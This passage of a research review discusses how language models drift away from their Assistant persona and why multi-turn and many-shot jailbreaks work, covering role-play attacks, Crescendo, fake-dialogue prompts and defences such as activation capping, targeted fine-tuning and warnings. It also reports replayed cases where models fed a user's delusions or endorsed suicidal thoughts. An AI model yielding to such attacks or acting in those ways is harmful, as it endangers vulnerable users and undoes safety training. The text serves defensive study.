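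The method builds on work by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions for single traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A persona vector for rudeness would track the model's state through a prompt full of insults better than the Assistant Axis, because the axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant but not which character it has moved towards. An angel and a demon, for example, lie about equally far along it.

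Pushing the models' activity along the axis changed their behaviour, so the axis measures something that affects what they write. Pushing it away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim a human name or a life story, and a strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing it towards the Assistant made them less likely to go along with jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. But together, the main directions along which roles differ account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

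### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user to make sure the results did not depend on one simulated user.

During coding and writing, the models stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the models' own awareness, even though nobody was attempting a jailbreak. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. This suggests that length alone doesn't weaken the Assistant, since coding conversations should then have had a similar effect.

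The average at each turn included only the conversations that reached that turn, so the later averages may describe a somewhat different set of conversations from the earlier ones. This seems unlikely to explain the contrast between subjects, because the contrast was large and consistent.

### The latest message or the whole conversation

A falling average might mean that evidence was accumulating or that users were writing different messages later in the conversation. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages for each model into lists of numbers representing their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits were associated with Assistant-like replies.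 Emotional disclosures, demands for a particular literary voice and questions about what it is like to be an AI were associated with replies further from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. They found that the latest message predicts the position better than it predicts the change in position. This counts against a simple picture in which each message pushes the model a little further from where it was, because the message should then predict the change better.

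Accumulation is still possible, because the latest message may predict the reply's position partly by carrying information about the whole conversation. A message about loneliness, for example, also shows that the conversation is about emotional problems, and replies in such conversations lie further from the Assistant, whatever the reason. The researchers also point out that users write each message in response to what came before. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier turns, a researcher could put the same final message after histories of one, five and fifteen turns and compare the replies.

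The measurement may be biased toward the latest message. It averages activity over the words of the reply, and an Assistant writing a pirate's speech on request will have some pirate-like activity. The measurement could therefore change even if the model's guess about who is speaking stays the same.

One case study suggests that the position can recover easily. Qwen began by playing a corrupt dealer in confidential information, and its replies started far from the Assistant. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it now refused the next one in half of the repeated runs, even though the instruction to play the dealer was still in its context. On the character-inference view, the ordinary requests were evidence for the Assistant and gradually outweighed the instruction. But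 a model that mainly responds to recent text would have behaved the same way.

### Position and harmful replies

To test whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety, Lu and colleagues wrote 2,750 opening exchanges, each combining one of the 275 roles with a harmless question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more harmful the second replies tended to be, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies near the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

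Here the model's internal state after one turn does predict its behaviour on the next, and the later questions were the same for every opening. But the instruction to play a role was still in the context, so it may have caused both the state's position and the harmful reply. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The demon gave more harmful replies than the angel at about the same distance, so the choice of character matters too.

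The researchers then prevented the activity from falling too far away from the Assistant, a method they call activation capping:

new position = the larger of the old position and a fixed minimum

If the minimum is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7. The researchers set the minimum at a level typical of the Assistant and applied it in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings they tried, so those settings may work a little less well on new jailbreaks.

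They also replayed conversations in which a model had given harmful replies, keeping the user's messages and capping the model's activity. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing delusions about having awakened the model. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen hedged its claims and Llama recognised the distress.

Capping shows that the position influences harmful behaviour, but not that every jailbreak works by changing the position. A push towards the Assistant could strengthen refusal even against an attack that did not change the character. The main test used role-play instructions, which change the character by design, rather than many-shot prompts or Crescendo. The models were all smaller than leading commercial ones and did not use extended reasoning.

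### How the model reads the request

An escalating conversation might instead change how the model interprets the request. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), using Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version with extra training to block harmful output. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity in single exchanges, where it distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99% accuracy. Then they applied it to the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations.

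One experiment kept each final reply the same and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read. As more turns were included, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. When a direct request for the same thing replaced the conversation, the share labelled harmful went back up.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message looks harmless in its context, so the model never enters the state in which it would refuse. If so, the model could be speaking as the ordinary Assistant throughout, helping with a request it represents as acceptable. This explanation is closest to the weakened-refusal view.

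Two further tests fit this account better than a changing guess about the speaker. In the first, the researchers put the whole conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the assistant's. The classifier's results hardly changed, although text written by the assistant should be better evidence about the assistant than the same text quoted by a user. In the second, they prevented the model from using its earlier replies when processing the final one. This raised the share of tokens labelled harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the effect.

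The study covers only five conversations, all successful attacks, so we can't tell whether failed attacks show the same trend. The researchers also acknowledge that a classifier trained on single exchanges may be responding to some other difference between those exchanges and long conversations.

Newer measurements complicate the idea that the model comes to see the conversation as harmless. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods. They looked for a direction in the models' activity that separated attacks from harmless conversations on matching topics. The two kinds of conversation became easier to separate at later turns, especially when the model could read the full history. This direction was only weakly related to the one that separated successful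 attacks from failed ones.

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. The model may represent a conversation as harmful and still fail to refuse, which is another form of the weakened-refusal view.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activity during the model's reply, using a classifier trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez measured it around the end of the user's message and derived their best-performing directions from multi-turn conversations. A long attack could look harmless by the standard of single exchanges and still differ clearly from an innocent conversation. Later messages in an attack may also be more explicit, which would make them easier to distinguish from innocent ones. Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether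 changing the activity changed the model's behaviour, so they may have extracted information that the model never uses.

Neither study measured the model's guess about which character is speaking. A much more informative study would track the model's position on the Assistant Axis and a signal for harmfulness through the same Crescendo conversations, including failed attempts. If the position on the axis fell before the model first complied, that would support the idea that the model changes its guess about the character. If it stayed level until the model complied, the change would more likely be in refusal or in how the model represented the request.

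### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that models settle at a stable distance from their goals instead of drifting without limit. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, models had to keep to a formal style while the user increasingly asked for a chatty one. In another, the models played customers of shops and airlines. The gap from the reference fluctuated but showed no runaway growth.

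The researchers also found that a large gap tended to shrink at the next turn, and they interpreted this as a force pulling the model back. Random fluctuation would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. In the customer task, the gap was already about as large in the early turns as in the later ones, so there was little drift to level off. Reminding the models of their goals usually reduced the gap; for Llama 3.1 8B, its estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. But these experiments measured how closely a model kept to a task, and a model can forget a customer's travel plans without changing character.

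*ContextEcho* (2026) studied character more directly, by observing how 23 recent models from ten organisations behaved in long coding sessions. One session ran to 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted only after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Lu and colleagues had found coding conversations stable, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns.

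These sessions also offered a natural test of how much the earlier text matters, because software replaces the older part of an overlong session with a summary (compaction). If the drift came from evidence accumulated in that text, removing it should at least partly bring back the Assistant. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change on the benchmark's scale was −0.03, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful difference. The summary may have preserved enough of the earlier manner to sustain the drift, or recent messages alone may have been enough. Rewriting the summaries in a neutral style would help distinguish these explanations.

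## What safety training and warnings change

Safety training might make a rude character less probable before the model reads a prompt. If the model infers which character is speaking, a many-shot jailbreak should then need more insults to work, but each insult would shift the model's guess as much as before. The intercept of the power law would rise and the exponent would stay the same. If training instead removed the behaviour, or taught the model to give little weight to examples of it, the exponent should fall or the floor of the curve, K, should rise.

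Under the pattern-learning view, too, training could delay the attack without changing how quickly it strengthens with more examples. In Anthropic's calculation with one attention head, training could make the head favour the start token more strongly. This would raise the constant c, so the attack would need more examples, but the exponent wouldn't change. A higher intercept with the same exponent therefore fits both views. It would count against the weakened-refusal view, under which training with many-shot prompts should remove most of the problem.

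### How far a lower prior delays the attack

In the earlier example of two characters, each curt remark doubled the odds of the rude one. Suppose training makes that character a hundred times less probable, and then a hundred times less probable again:

| Prior odds of the rude character | Crossover if every remark counts in full | Crossover if evidence grows as √N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 13 | 177 |
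| 1 to 1,000,000 | 20 | 397 |
| 1 to 100,000,000 | 27 | 706 |

If every remark counts in full, each hundredfold cut delays the crossover by only about seven remarks. With the square-root discount, each cut delays it by more than 200 remarks, which might be enough for a model with a short context window but not for one with a long window.

From the first row to the last, the log odds double and the square-root crossover quadruples. The invented power law with an exponent of 0.5 also needed four times as many examples when C doubled, so the length of the delay wouldn't show which formula is right.

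These figures hold only if training changes nothing but the prior. But training that makes the Assistant more polite also makes each curt remark stronger evidence. If each remark quadrupled the odds after training instead of doubling them, ten remarks would be enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, compared with 13 before training. Training could therefore make the attack easier under exact updating.

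### Ordinary and targeted training at Anthropic

Anthropic measured the curves for insults at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for deception during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose during training, but the exponent did not fall. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more sharply peaked, which might raise the score of any unusual reply. Anthropic checked this by rescoring the insults with flatter and sharper versions of the probabilities. The best setting lowered the scores only slightly compared with the rise during training.

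They then added the attack to the supervised training data. Each prompt had one to ten examples, and the final reply was always good. The prompts covered all eight combinations of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to ten examples had the same result in another model, Claude Instant. The floor, K, didn't shift significantly either, so there was no sign that training had removed the behaviour.

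This is hard for the weakened-refusal view to explain, because the training data was no longer limited to ordinary chats. The training prompts were short, at ten examples, but that is a weak defense of the view because the tests also covered prompts that short, and the researchers report no flattening there. However, they measured the effect of the targeted training only by scoring existing replies, so the trained models may still have refused nearly every request.

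After supervised training, bad examples still made bad replies more likely, but good examples no longer made good replies more likely. We would expect this from a model that is already almost certain the Assistant is speaking. If the chance of a rude speaker is one in a million, polite examples can raise the Assistant's probability by at most a millionth, but rude examples can still lower it a great deal. An equally simple explanation, from the pattern-learning view, is that the model had already learned what good answers look like, so the good examples added nothing.

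### Before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had lower prior probabilities for harmful replies and for the three malign personality traits, but the posterior probabilities still approached 1 as examples accumulated. The researchers conclude that tuning changes the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of the behaviour intact, perhaps because tuning uses much less computation than pretraining.

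The formula already implies that enough examples will always bring the rude character's probability close to 1, as long as a rude reply is more probable under the rude character than under the Assistant. The result is informative because this happened within the model's context window.

It is also hard to be sure that only the prior changed, because a lower prior and a smaller K (how much each example counts in this formula) both delay the crossover. Only the steepness of the curve distinguishes them. The formula fitted instruction-tuned models well on the personality questions but badly on the jailbreaks, so the jailbreak estimates are less reliable.

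Arora and colleagues got clearer results from small models they trained on five artificial sources. They tuned these models further on text from only one source, then tried to bring back the others with examples in the prompt. A little supervised tuning strongly shifted the prior towards the favoured source, but the models could still predict the other sources once the examples identified them. Heavier tuning damaged that ability too, and larger models needed more tuning before the examples stopped working.

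Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed more than the prior. It gives the model pairs of preferred and rejected texts and trains it to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even while both probabilities fall. In these models, DPO made predictions worse for every source, including the favoured one, so it damaged behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. All four formulas that the researchers compared also fitted the curves less well as DPO went on.

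### Training that flattens the curve

Meta claimed much better results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reporting that targeted training effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 examples. It measured how often its models gave prohibited replies, not how fast the probability of such replies rose. In later tests, Arora and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking could still work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from the same family, as did Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*.

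Panickssery, who had also worked on Anthropic's paper, and Ackerman then flattened the curve by training the model further on about 4,000 examples. Some of these were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 bad exchanges, followed by a proper final reply. Half of the many-shot prompts used the model's standard speaker labels, and the other half put the invented dialogue inside the user's message with made-up labels. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to protect the model's other abilities.

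They tested the model with up to 48 examples on insults and on three sets of harmful requests. Here are the results with the standard labels. The rates are for the longest prompts, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test set | Inappropriate replies before training | After training | Slope of the curve after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96% | 0% | +0.001 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 2% | −0.011 |
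| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 (28 examples) | 21% | 4% | +0.002 |

A slope of zero means extra examples don't change the score. A positive slope means they make the bad reply slightly *less* likely. Sets 2 and 3 came from sources the researchers had not used in training, so the model hadn't simply memorised the attacks.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anthropic had not because their training data included made-up labels. They report that without these labels, the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may also explain the difference, since Anthropic trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as the ones they tested. The slope might therefore return in longer prompts. For set 1, where the curve still fell, they estimate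 that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, which would require a context window about four times as long as the one they used.

The training did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. One test gave the model strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The trained model learned the rule from the examples as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, and it scored about the same on a standard conversation test. Its replies in long, harmless conversations were still appropriate, but the judges preferred the original model's, 53% to 22% in one comparison. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists, which some users might not mind.

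This is the best evidence so far that training can lower the exponent without damaging general in-context learning. It supports the weakened-refusal view, because training on the right prompts removed most of the problem. If the pattern-learning view is right, the model must have learned to stop continuing one kind of pattern but not others. If the character-inference view is right, the model may have learned that the misbehaving "assistant" in such prompts is a different character, so the examples are no longer evidence about the real assistant.

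An experiment in the paper's appendix gives this last idea some support. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's bad replies, on the theory that this would sharpen the distinction between the two speakers. This flattened the curves very well, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour. They also tried marking each speaker by adding a different signal to the model's internal activity, but this never reliably beat ordinary fine-tuning. This result is a little surprising if confusion about the speaker is the main problem.

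### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anthropic also tested two defences that change only the prompt. The first added 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before the attack. The second added a short warning before the attack that the question might be a trick, and a reminder after the final question to answer only if this didn't conflict with the model's principles. On 256 harmful questions, with 205 harmful examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals, and 2% with the warning and reminder.

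The refusals had about the effect we would expect if examples count as roughly equal evidence. Based on Claude 2.0's earlier rates, averaged over the four kinds of misuse, removing about 40 of the 205 harmful examples would have had the same effect. Each refusal therefore offset roughly two harmful examples, although a test of 256 questions is too small to give a precise ratio. An attention head that averages its examples would also change little, because refusals made up only 9% of the exchanges.

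The warnings are much harder to fit into this picture. They lowered the success rate to 2%, the same rate the undefended model averaged with 16 harmful examples. A few sentences therefore had the same effect as removing about 190 examples, so the model can't be giving every piece of text equal weight.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* gives a formula in which examples can have different weights. Each harmful example adds to the log odds, each harmless one subtracts from them, and the effects of similar harmful examples partly overlap. A powerful warning could fit this formula, but the formula doesn't predict how powerful a given warning should be. The researchers also found that adding eight harmless examples to ordinary prompts lowered one model's average benchmark score from 79.1 to 76.8, and a smaller model's from 59.2 to 56.1.

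### Content or position

Anthropic's two defences differed in position as well as content. The refusals came only before the attack, tens of thousands of tokens from the reply, while the warning defence put a reminder right before the reply. Much of the warnings' effect may therefore be due to their position.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* suggests that a refusal's position matters. Its defence, a single refused request placed after the final question, worked well. If order made no difference, one refusal should hardly do better than 20 refusals.

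The paper explains this without referring to a character. It treats the harmful examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning that moves the model's representation of the question away from the region associated with refusal. On this account, the added refusal moves it back. But these models read from left to right, so text placed after a question can't change how the model has already processed that question. The refusal must take effect later, as the model begins its reply.

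*Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that instructions in the system prompt, which comes at the start, became less effective as the context grew. They defended well against several single-message jailbreaks in short contexts, but in long ones the model did worse with the instructions than without them. Changes made directly to the model's internal activity at every token kept working. Perhaps, then, Anthropic's opening warning had little effect and most of the benefit came from the closing reminder, but Anthropic's results don't separate the two.

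Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which puts more text between the attack and the reply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were only slightly susceptible to many-shot attacks that asked for help with misuse. In another test, more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, but the success rate fell towards zero once the model reasoned for long enough, with no change to its weights. A model's own reasoning might work like a reminder, or give the model a chance to recognise the attack.

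### What each view can say about the warning

Character inference could account for the warning's effect by treating the warning as one strong piece of evidence. The warning cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, which divides the odds of success by about 77. If we apply the same cut to the two-character example with the square-root discount, the crossover moves from 177 examples to 382. The warning would then resemble the pushes in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which shift the prior odds by a fixed amount, and a longer attack should overcome it.

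A more interesting reply is that the warning changes what the examples are evidence of. Suppose somebody shows us a hundred rude letters signed by a polite friend. If we learn that a stranger forged them, they are no longer evidence about the friend, however many there are. Similarly, a model that has reason to think the exchanges are a trick should stop treating them as the Assistant's past behaviour. This would also explain the positive slopes after fine-tuning, because a long series of bad exchanges looks more like a trick than a short one.

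This reply is plausible, but it complicates the account. The model now has to guess who wrote the transcript as well as who is speaking, and the number of examples no longer predicts much unless we also know how suspicious the model is.

The pattern-learning view needs an addition too. The warnings contain no examples of refusal, so they give the model no pattern of refusal to continue. Supporters of this view can say that models also learn to follow instructions, and that a recent instruction can override a pattern. That seems right, but it means pattern learning alone can't explain when the attack works.

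On the weakened-refusal view, the character never changed, and the reminder brought back a refusal that the long prompt had suppressed. This explains well why the reminder's position matters, especially if refusal depends mainly on the first few words of the reply. One could test this view by adding the same warnings to prompts full of insults and then asking a harmless question, such as one about Cantonese opera. If the model became polite again, the warnings must be restoring more than refusal.

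The position and content of the defence also need separate tests, with refusals and warnings of equal length placed before the attack, after it, or both. Longer prompts would help show how a warning works. If it only shifts the odds by a fixed amount, its effect should wear off as the number of examples rises from 205 to 1,000 or more. If it makes the model disregard the examples, the attack's success rate should stay near 2%.
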